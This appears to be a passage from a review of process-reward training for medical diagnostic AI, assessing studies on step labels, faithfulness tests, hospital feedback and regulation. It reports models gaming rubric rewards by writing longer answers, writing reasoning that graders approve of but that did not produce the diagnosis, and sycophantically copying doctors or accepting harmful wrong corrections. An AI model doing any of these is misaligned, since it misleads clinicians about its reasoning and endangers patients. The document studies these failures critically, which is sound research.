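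This experiment comes fairly close to comparing human with machine reasoning, but the two training sets also differ in format. ASCENT trains a model to reason from partial information, which is what the test requires. Choi and colleagues reply that both trained models produced answers in the same format, so the model trained on ASCENT can't have learned only a style. Practice at working in stages could still explain much of the gain, whether doctors or a machine wrote the text. Training another version on the DeepSeek-R1 drafts from before the doctors edited them would be a simple way to find out.

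All of these scores also depend on the correct impressions that ASCENT supplies from earlier stages. When Choi and colleagues made each model continue from its own impressions instead, the F1 of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that had done best on the test, fell from 0.72 to 0.10. The ASCENT-trained 32-billion-parameter model fell from 0.54 to 0.01. o3-mini gave a wrong impression in 275 problems and recovered in none of them.

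Errors probably build up in this way, but they can't account for the whole collapse. At the first graded stage, where there is no earlier impression to inherit, o3-mini already scored only 0.14 on its own, compared with 0.66 in the version that supplies correct impressions. The model should have had the same information in both versions at that stage, so something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the scoring. The later stages do fit with accumulating errors. By the third stage, o3-mini had improved from 0.66 to 0.82 with correct impressions, but had declined from 0.14 to 0.03 on its own. Because its scores on its own were so low from the start, it's hard to say how much the accumulated errors lowered them.

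Clinicians also wrote the reasoning in MedCaseReasoning, a collection of about 14,000 diagnostic questions based on published case reports. Wu and colleagues, who released it in 2025, reported that fine-tuning on this reasoning raised diagnostic accuracy by an average of 29% and coverage of the clinicians' reasoning by 41%. Both are relative gains over the original models. These gains show that the material is useful for training, but not whether a model would have learned as much from the same cases with only the diagnoses attached. The physicians who reviewed the reasoning for MedPRMBench also found faults in it.

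### Step rewards compared with outcome rewards

*FaithMed* reports one of the closest comparisons between outcome supervision and step labels. Clinicians helped design criteria for five skills: asking a clear clinical question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. A language model merged or rewrote overlapping and unclear criteria, reducing the list from 26 to 15, and a medical expert made the final edits. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then used the criteria to label each step during training, so the labels did not come from clinicians.

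The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which could search medical literature as they reasoned. Some versions first learned to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical tests.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Final answer and a score for the whole trace | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
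| Final answer and a score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

When the model was trained without imitation, adding step scores to outcome-only training produced an average gain of 5.8 points. The paper's introduction gives 10.8 for this comparison, but its tables don't support that figure. Giving one score to the whole trace added almost nothing, so the gain came from telling the model which step had met the criteria. This is good evidence for grading steps separately, even when a machine does the grading.

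The gains were much smaller after imitation, at 1.1 and 2.1 points. Copying a stronger model's traces may teach many of the same habits as the step rewards. For the 4-billion-parameter model without imitation, more than half of the gain came from one test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on a health-knowledge test. An average score across exam questions like these is only a rough guide to how well a model diagnoses patients.

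The largest gain from a process reward was in eye disease, and it required no labels from doctors. In *Fundus-R1*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read retinal images. One version earned rewards for the right answer and format. The other also earned a process reward from a language model, Qwen3-Max, which judged its reasoning. If the answer was right, Qwen3-Max compared the reasoning with a machine-made list of findings in the image and added 0.4, 0 or −0.4. If the answer was wrong, reasoning that fitted the textbook description of the wrong disease still earned 0.2.

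The process reward raised the average score on three tests from 60.4 to 68.4. That average weights the tests equally, but the score rose by only 2.4 points on the largest, which has about 92,000 questions, and by 13.5 on the smallest, which has 1,560. The judge gave each reasoning trace a single grade, so this is evidence for rewarding the reasoning but not for grading individual steps.

Deng and colleagues checked the judge against people on 100 plausible traces and 100 flawed ones. It approved 19 of the flawed traces and rejected 23 of the plausible ones, for a kappa of 0.58. The list of findings was also noisy. On images with known lesions, the model that made the list detected an average of 66% of those present and correctly ruled out 65% of those absent. Such a rough signal helped surprisingly much, perhaps in part because most of the benefit came from textbook knowledge. When the judge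 used only the textbook description, the average was 66.8, compared with 62.6 when it used only the findings in the image. The reward may have taught the model more about what each disease should look like than about what was in the image.

Judging the reasoning can also make a model worse. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned clinical guidelines into 2,793 small computer programs that take facts about a patient and return the recommended action. The researchers used the programs to generate training questions and ran them to get the correct answers, so no doctor had to label anything. After some initial fine-tuning, they rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for giving the right action, and its average accuracy on four clinical tests reached 58.9%. When they started from the same point and added a reward from a language model for reasoning consistent with the guideline, the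 average was 56.2%, and the model did worse on all four tests.

It isn't clear why the reward for reasoning helped in one case and hurt in the other. The guideline model had already learned from written explanations of the code, so it may have had little left to gain, as in the *FaithMed* versions that began with imitation. But the retinal model had also started by imitating written traces. Alternatively, a noisy judge may do more harm when the outcome reward is already reliable. Testing this would require varying the judge's quality while keeping the model and cases the same.

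### Larger and newer models

Most of these gains come from models that are small by current standards. The largest model in the training comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and the step rewards were tested on models with 4 billion or fewer. Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit shrinks as models get larger. ASCENT training helped the 32-billion-parameter model about as much as the smaller one, but the rewards in *FaithMed* added 6.8 points to its 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4.7 to its larger one.

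A strong general model can also do better than a smaller one with special training. On ASCENT, o3-mini, which had no training on the dataset, scored 0.69 when it gave reasons first, compared with 0.63 for the trained 32-billion-parameter model. But the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 0.57, mostly because it suggested too many wrong conditions.

In more recent results on MedCaseReasoning from Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.0 diagnosed 55.0% of the cases correctly and DeepSeek-V4 52.5%. The guideline-trained model reached 41.4%, up from 32.7% before training, but its traces covered 62.8% of the clinicians' reasoning steps, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5.0. A model can apparently reproduce more of the clinicians' reasoning than another model and still diagnose less accurately. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which Shen and colleagues used as a judge but did not include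 in this comparison.

A test of the strongest models would have to measure whether doctors' grades still correct any mistakes. If a model already asks about the contrast reaction every time, a thousand more labels on contrast scans will teach it nothing. The labels would be most useful for mistakes that the model still makes and other models don't detect.

### Whether the reasoning produces the diagnosis

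Grading each step is supposed to improve a model's diagnoses by improving its reasoning, which works only if the diagnoses depend on the written reasoning. The words "knee surgery" and "breathless" alone might determine a diagnosis of embolism, and the six steps the model then writes would only justify it. Grading those steps could improve the justification without changing the diagnosis.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *FaithMed* instead uses the word to mean that the reasoning rests on evidence. A model could cite the right guideline for every step and still have chosen its diagnosis for some other reason.

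One way to test faithfulness is to interfere with the trace. A tester can cut it off after a few steps and ask for the diagnosis, delete one step and let the model finish, or change what a step says. If the diagnosis stays the same, the missing or altered text probably had little influence on it. For deletion, the influence of step i is

dᵢ = P(a | x, s) − P(a | x, s without sᵢ)

where x is the patient's record, s is the full trace and P(a) is the probability that the model gives diagnosis a. Suppose the model diagnoses embolism in 20 out of 20 attempts with the full trace, 19 without the swollen calf, and 12 without the step that reads the scan. The calf step has an influence of 0.05 and the scan step 0.40.

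A model can score low on these tests even when it used the steps it wrote. If two steps each support the diagnosis well enough alone, deleting either one changes nothing. The model may also work out the missing step again from the record. In medicine, a low score can even be a good sign, because a model that ignores a false statement in its own trace counts as less faithful but is safer for the patient.

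Choi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 75 ASCENT cases by changing the most recent earlier impression. The changes lowered o3-mini's F1 by at most 0.05. The ASCENT-trained model still scored 0.63 when the earlier impression was an unrelated disease, but only 0.15 when it was too vague. Its answers clearly depended on the earlier text, though not in the way a doctor would want. In the embolism case, an early impression of "heart or lung disease" might do more damage than one of "kidney stones". However, doctors or machines had written those impressions, so the test doesn't show how much a model relies on steps it wrote itself.

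*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) cites a finding by Basu and Chakraborty (2026) that testers can often remove individual reasoning steps without changing the answer. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of a 31-billion-parameter model that the researchers had adapted to diagnose mothers and children. They gave it 434 cases and limited its reasoning to 3,000 tokens. In 94 cases, it failed to give a usable answer within the limit, but 75 of the unfinished reasoning traces contained a stated diagnosis. When the researchers then made the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of those 75 cases.

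In those cases, the model had usually settled on an answer before it stopped writing. In 35 of the 75, it had stated the same choice at least twice near the end. Grading the later steps of such a trace would mostly mean grading repetition. But the later text occasionally mattered. In one case, the model had settled on juvenile arthritis, then correctly changed its answer to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, when asked to finish.

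Writing out the reasoning also seems to have helped overall. Adewuyi and colleagues arranged the cases in 217 pairs, with the details in each pair pointing to different diagnoses. The model got both cases right in 116 pairs when it answered directly, and in 138 when it wrote out its reasoning and had a chance to finish. The reasoning therefore probably affected the answers, although this result doesn't show which steps were useful.

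Patel tested whether models reason consistently across patients. A model with a stable way of diagnosing kidney disease should produce more similar reasoning traces for two kidney patients than for a kidney patient and a heart patient. Patel collected 750 traces from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 difficult published cases. GPT-5.4 converted each trace into a graph of findings, diagnoses and the links between them. The average similarity was 0.475 for related cases and 0.472 for unrelated ones. Two models' traces for the same case were also about as similar when both diagnoses were wrong (0.484) as when both were right (0.488).

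This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks. Most of the similarity score reflected the general shape of the graphs, which was alike for nearly all cases. The part that compared medical content relied mainly on matching labels and was unreliable. When Patel converted the same trace twice, the content scores averaged only 0.43 out of 1. A measure that noisy could miss much real consistency. The test also didn't include a comparison with doctors, whose written explanations might vary just as much.

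Training on reasoning text can make the text less informative, because a model may learn to write what graders approve of without changing how it reaches its diagnosis.

Changing the patient's findings instead of the trace avoids some of these problems. Shen and colleagues took 100 cases based on guidelines that their model hadn't trained on and altered one finding in each so that the recommended action should change. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the cases and supplied the reference answers. The guideline-trained model gave the right action for 74 of the original cases, but it was also right about the altered version in only 51 of those.

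Two language models also judged whether the written reasoning supported the action. The guideline-trained model chose the right action in 68.3% of 300 cases, but one judge accepted both the action and the reasoning in 58.9% of cases and the other in 60.1%. By that measure, roughly one in eight of its correct actions had a faulty explanation.

The same kind of test would work for the contrast scan in the embolism case. A tester could write three versions of the record, one where the woman's earlier reaction was a mild rash, one where it was a severe collapse, and one that doesn't describe it. A well-trained model should adjust its plan to the severity of the reaction and, if the description is missing, ask what happened. If it places the same order every time, training hasn't fixed the problem, even if the trace includes a careful discussion of allergies.

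## Using step-level feedback in clinical practice

A tester can rewrite the woman's record to say how bad her earlier contrast reaction was, but a hospital has to work with whatever someone typed at the time, which may be a single word in an allergy list. Most of the evidence so far comes from exam questions, published cases and synthetic patients, and a model trained on these will be given different material in a clinic.

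### From vignettes to patient records

Hospital records are longer and messier than exam cases. Exam writers know the answer before they start, so they pick the findings that matter, leave out most of the rest, and make sure the facts agree. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on raw records of vital signs, drug doses, laboratory results and notes. The model can process up to 65,536 tokens about one patient, roughly as much text as a short book.

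Entries in a long record can contradict each other. One might list a contrast allergy while another describes a later contrast scan that caused no reaction. Grading instructions therefore have to define "matches the record" for cases where entries conflict. A step that relies on one entry without mentioning the conflicting one should probably count as incorrect.

Missing findings are harder to grade. The swollen calf in the embolism trace was an error because the record didn't mention one. On a ward, that omission could mean the calf looked normal or that nobody checked. The best next step would be to ask someone to examine the leg, which most vignettes don't allow. The model in *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real practice because it starts from a vague complaint and requests each examination or test from a physician. In most of the paper's experiments, though,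 GPT-4o played the physician and answered from a complete case file, so someone had already collected the findings.

One of the better arguments for step labels in routine care is that they don't require a confirmed diagnosis, which some patients never get. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, began with 78 published hospital cases and dropped 17, mostly because the opening description didn't contain enough information to reach the diagnosis, but a clinic can't drop its patients. If the woman's D-dimer result is low and her breathlessness fades, she may go home without anyone learning what caused it. Outcome supervision can't use such a case, but doctors can still grade each step by what was known at the time.

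A new guideline can also make some of those labels wrong. If developers record which version of a guideline each label followed, they can find the affected steps and have doctors grade them again. The PRM will keep scoring steps by the old guideline until developers retrain it.

### Rewards from what the care team did next

Nagar and colleagues make up for the shortage of confirmed answers by using what happened later in each patient's stay. They took admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, and cut each one at a random point, usually near the middle. The diagnostic model receives only the part before the cut. Another model, Qwen3-32B, receives the whole record and writes a question for a doctor to answer at that point, a reference answer supported by at least one later event, and a rubric specific to that patient.

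Each criterion in the rubric has a weight between −10 and +10. Qwen3-32B also decides which criteria an answer meets, so no doctor grades the answers used for training. The reward is

r = clip[(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)]

where clip turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. This is a single score for the whole response, including its reasoning, so it is coarser than a set of step labels.

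A hypothetical rubric for the embolism case might give 10 points for asking about the earlier contrast reaction, 8 for choosing a scan that can confirm a clot, 6 for naming two alternatives, 6 for citing the surgery, and −8 for relying on a finding that isn't in the record. The trace earns 8 + 6 − 8 = 6 points out of 30, or 0.20. Without the invented swollen calf, it would earn 0.47. Unlike the coverage scores described earlier, this reward can penalise invented findings if the rubric has a criterion for them.

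The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.91% on questions about 7,927 held-out admissions, compared with 77.83% for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning on the rubrics raised the original Qwen3-8B's score from 75.28% to 77.95%, about level with GPT-5. The other seven points came from merging, in which the team kept only the largest 15% or so of the changes that training had made to the weights. Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the finished model, unlike GPT-5, had been trained using scores from the same model that graded the test.

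The trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Its biggest lead was in completeness, where it scored 80.9% to GPT-5's 59.6%, and it led by only 2.7 points on diagnosis questions. The reward has no term for length, so a model can raise its score by listing every action a rubric might mention. Nagar and colleagues also attribute the longer answers to the rubric reward.

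Four board-certified physicians (two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors) checked the method and considered 89% of the machine-written criteria suitable. When they applied the criteria to the trained model's answers, Qwen3-32B's grades matched theirs 76.7% of the time, a kappa of 0.42. Agreement among the doctors was higher, with a kappa of 0.70. Their screen also showed the later events and the reference answer, which makes hindsight bias more likely.

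In blinded comparisons with GPT-5, the surgeons preferred the trained model 85.6% of the time, but the family doctors preferred it 48.0% of the time. Length may explain much of the difference. Across all comparisons where both surgeons picked the same answer, they picked the longer one 98.7% of the time. One surgeon said a decision-support tool should be comprehensive because missing something is negligence. One family doctor wanted the answer first and fewer low-yield tests.

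The surgeons' median decision times were 13 and 18 seconds. Reading two answers of average length in full would take seven or eight minutes, not counting time spent on the patient's record. The timer may have missed some of the surgeons' reading, but their preferences are still weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning in the answers.

The written comments are more informative, although one family doctor wrote most of them. In 14 cases, that doctor found that the model described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies. The model also often proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient was already taking, the same kind of mistake as the missed contrast allergy.

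A public hospital has used the model for more than six months to draft patient notes. Doctors there design their own templates, choose which sections the model drafts, such as the assessment or the plan, and accept or edit each draft before saving it. Nagar and colleagues report that the model has processed over 1.03 trillion tokens. They report nothing about missed diagnoses, complications or deaths, and no comparison with wards that lacked the system. The deployment shows that the hospital finds the model useful enough to keep, perhaps because it saves typing, but not whether patients do better.

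### Whether the care team was right

The method assumes that what the care team did next was right. Suppose the woman's team ordered CT angiography without asking about her allergy, and she had no reaction. Her record would show a scan, a clot and a recovery. A rubric based on it would reward ordering the scan and might not mention the allergy. One surgeon added 30 criteria that the machine-written rubrics lacked, including eight that called for a physical examination first.

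A team's actions also depend on things unrelated to good reasoning, such as which scanner is free. Some rubrics quoted a later event, and Nagar and colleagues acknowledge that this can penalise an answer that was reasonable given the earlier information.

To make the later actions more trustworthy, the researchers excluded admissions followed by death or readmission within two years. But this hides the results of dangerous decisions. If 1,000 patients have a contrast scan without anyone checking their allergies, and ten react badly and either die or return to hospital, the filter removes those ten, and skipping the check looks perfectly safe in the remaining 990 records.

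The exclusion also removes patients who died despite excellent care and keeps those who recovered despite poor care. This is outcome bias again, applied to whole admissions. Hospitals need help with very old and very sick patients, but both the training and the test underrepresent them. The doctors' comments mentioned age 66 times, and the model met only 3% of the related criteria. The filter may have contributed to this, but Nagar and colleagues didn't test whether it did.

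A better check would be to have doctors review a sample of the team's decisions without knowing how the patients fared. The sample could include some patients who died, and the doctors could correct the reference answer where the team made a mistake. This would bring back some of the cost the method avoids, but the sample wouldn't need to be large to show how often the assumption fails.

### Feedback from ordinary work

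Once a hospital uses a system like this, doctors correct its drafts every day, and developers could collect those edits as training data. But an edit doesn't show why the doctor made it. If a doctor deletes "swollen calf" from a draft, the model may have invented the finding, the swelling may have gone down since, or the doctor may want the examination described elsewhere. The original step was wrong only in the first case. A button with a few choices, such as "false", "out of date" and "style", would make the edit much more useful.

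Without that information, a model may mostly learn style. Before building CLR-voyance, Nagar and colleagues trained a model on the hospital's own notes. It reliably reproduced the drafting style but kept failing on the sections that required reasoning.

Few doctors have time for full grading. At ten minutes a trace, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend over three hours grading. If grading is voluntary, the labels will come disproportionately from doctors with quieter shifts or strong opinions. Emergency departments, where most patients like the woman with the embolism arrive, may contribute very few labels. Even in the CLR-voyance study, one of the four physicians left only one comment across 676 criteria. Hospitals would probably get better labels by paying doctors for a few protected hours of grading than by adding a form to every case.

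Developers should treat an unedited draft as unlabelled until someone has reviewed it, because doctors may leave a draft unedited when they have missed an error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and doctors correct 60 of them and leave the other 940 drafts unedited. If those 940 go into the training set as correct, 40 of them will be wrong. Although that is only about 4%, training on errors that doctors failed to notice would make the model more likely to produce mistakes that its reviewers miss.

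Doctors who have found a system reliable for months will come to over-rely on it and check it less carefully, so the edit rate can fall while the error rate stays the same. To find out whether a falling edit rate reflects fewer errors or less careful checking, a hospital could send a random sample of cases to a second doctor who hasn't seen the model's draft. It could also occasionally ask the treating doctor to write down a differential diagnosis before seeing the model's.

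Patients who agree to treatment haven't necessarily agreed to help train a product. Step labels also need more context than most feedback, since a grade on the contrast scan is hard to interpret without the allergy record. That context may identify a patient with an unusual history even after the name is removed. Nagar and colleagues couldn't release their model or rubrics because of privacy contracts and non-disclosure agreements with the hospital's network. They think the recurring 45-year-old man comes from a case that the original Qwen3-8B memorised, which shows why hospitals should worry about what a trained model might repeat. Doctors need protection too, because a log of their edits also records their own mistakes, and they may grade less honestly if a manager can read it.

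### Correcting a model during a case

When a doctor corrects a model in conversation, the correction changes the text the model is working from but not its weights, so the next patient gets the same model. The correction becomes training data only if someone saves it, checks it and trains on it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this kind of collaboration with 70 US doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 given special instructions but no extra training. In one group the AI gave its analysis first, and in the other the doctor did. The AI then compared the two views and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

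One doctor noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the temperature was only 99.6°F, and the AI agreed and revised its interpretation. The correction helped with that case, but participants had to start a new conversation for every patient, so nothing carried over to the next one.

A doctor's input can also make a model less independent. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases for signs that the AI was copying the doctor. When the AI went first, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases. When the doctor went first, this rose to 48%, even though the AI's instructions were to do its own analysis.

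Lopez and colleagues measured how added input affected accuracy in the 61 cases they kept, using 21 configurations of eight models. Each model received the case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and suggested next steps, or with misleading input that left out the correct diagnosis. Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain must come from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations.

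The misleading input also included harmful next steps, which clinicians had rated for severity. Over 20 attempts per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the attempts cut the average across all configurations from 32.1% to 5.3%, while retaining 73% of the experts' helpful steps.

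In a further test, a simulated doctor argued with the model's diagnosis. The table shows how often models changed their minds.

| Model | Was wrong, accepted the right diagnosis | Was right, accepted a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 12% | 7% |

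GPT-4o ends up about as accurate as the last person who challenged its answer. GPT-5 with reasoning is much less likely to adopt a doctor's mistake, but it also fails to change its answer in response to nearly three-quarters of valid corrections. Newer models may balance the two better, but a hospital would have to test this, because a model's accuracy when working alone doesn't show how it responds to corrections.

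Adding a statement that the doctor was not confident recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested, without reducing the benefit of expert input, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues argue that a more effective remedy will require changes in training. Step labels could help. Doctors could grade the step at which a model accepts or rejects an argument and mark it correct only if the stated reason fits the record, though neither study tried this.

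Feedback also becomes less reliable when the model copies the doctor. If a doctor suggests embolism, the model repeats it, and the same doctor marks that step correct, the doctor is approving their own idea. Developers should save the model's reasoning from before the doctor's input and have someone grade that version.

### When the model is better than its graders

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI working alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of about 90%, and the doctors who worked with it did no better. The trial used only six written cases and a version of GPT-4 from around the start of 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. Xu and colleagues had specialists judge their model's diagnoses for 160 real hospital cases, and report that it could substitute for a specialist in 60% to 75% of cases in many departments, including lung medicine. Many graders may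 already be weaker diagnosticians than the models they grade, or may soon be.

A grader whose skill stays the same becomes less useful as the model improves. Suppose a doctor labels 85% of steps correctly, whether the step is sound or wrong. If 30% of the model's steps are wrong, 71% of the steps the doctor marks incorrect are actually wrong. That share falls to 39% when 10% of the model's steps are wrong, and to 10% when 2% are.

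However, doctors can still check facts such as the swollen calf against the record, whatever their diagnostic skill. They can also examine the patient and ask what happened after the last contrast scan, whereas a model has only what someone has typed. Their grades should therefore stay useful longer for facts, safety checks and local practicalities than for questions such as whether embolism or pneumonia should come first on the list.

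One way to use graders who are weaker than the model is to require evidence for every "incorrect" label, such as a line in the record or a passage in a guideline. Another person can check a citation without being a better diagnostician than the model. Confirmed diagnoses from thousands of similar patients would probably be a better guide to the order of a differential than one doctor's opinion.

Replacing doctors' grades with outcomes altogether would bring back the original problem. Xu and colleagues reward each step according to whether the final answer is right and how little work the step creates for physicians. If two strategies reach the right diagnosis, the one that asks for less help scores higher. For the woman with the embolism, asking about her earlier contrast reaction could lower the reward. Their system uses a separate model to spot high-risk situations and lets a physician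 take over at any time.

### What regulators require

US and EU rules both address whether a doctor can check and overrule a system's advice. Neither requires developers to train systems on doctors' step labels.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), which replaced a version from 6 January, explains which software is exempt. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets criteria in US law. To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that person review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

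For that last criterion, the FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected. In the embolism case, a good display would show that the record lists a contrast allergy but doesn't describe the reaction. A reasoning trace could help meet this recommendation, but a long one might not, since the FDA also warns against information overload. A trace that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer could give the doctor false confidence.

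Software for suspected pulmonary embolism would probably not be exempt, even if its reasoning were clear. The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also warns that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could cover many areas of health care.

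The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that AI-enabled medical devices remain in that class. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override its advice.

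These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Diagnostic software regulated as a medical device should generally fall under the later date.

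The duties could still change before then. The law firm Cobalt notes that the European Commission may reduce the Act's requirements for medical devices where device law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for these products.
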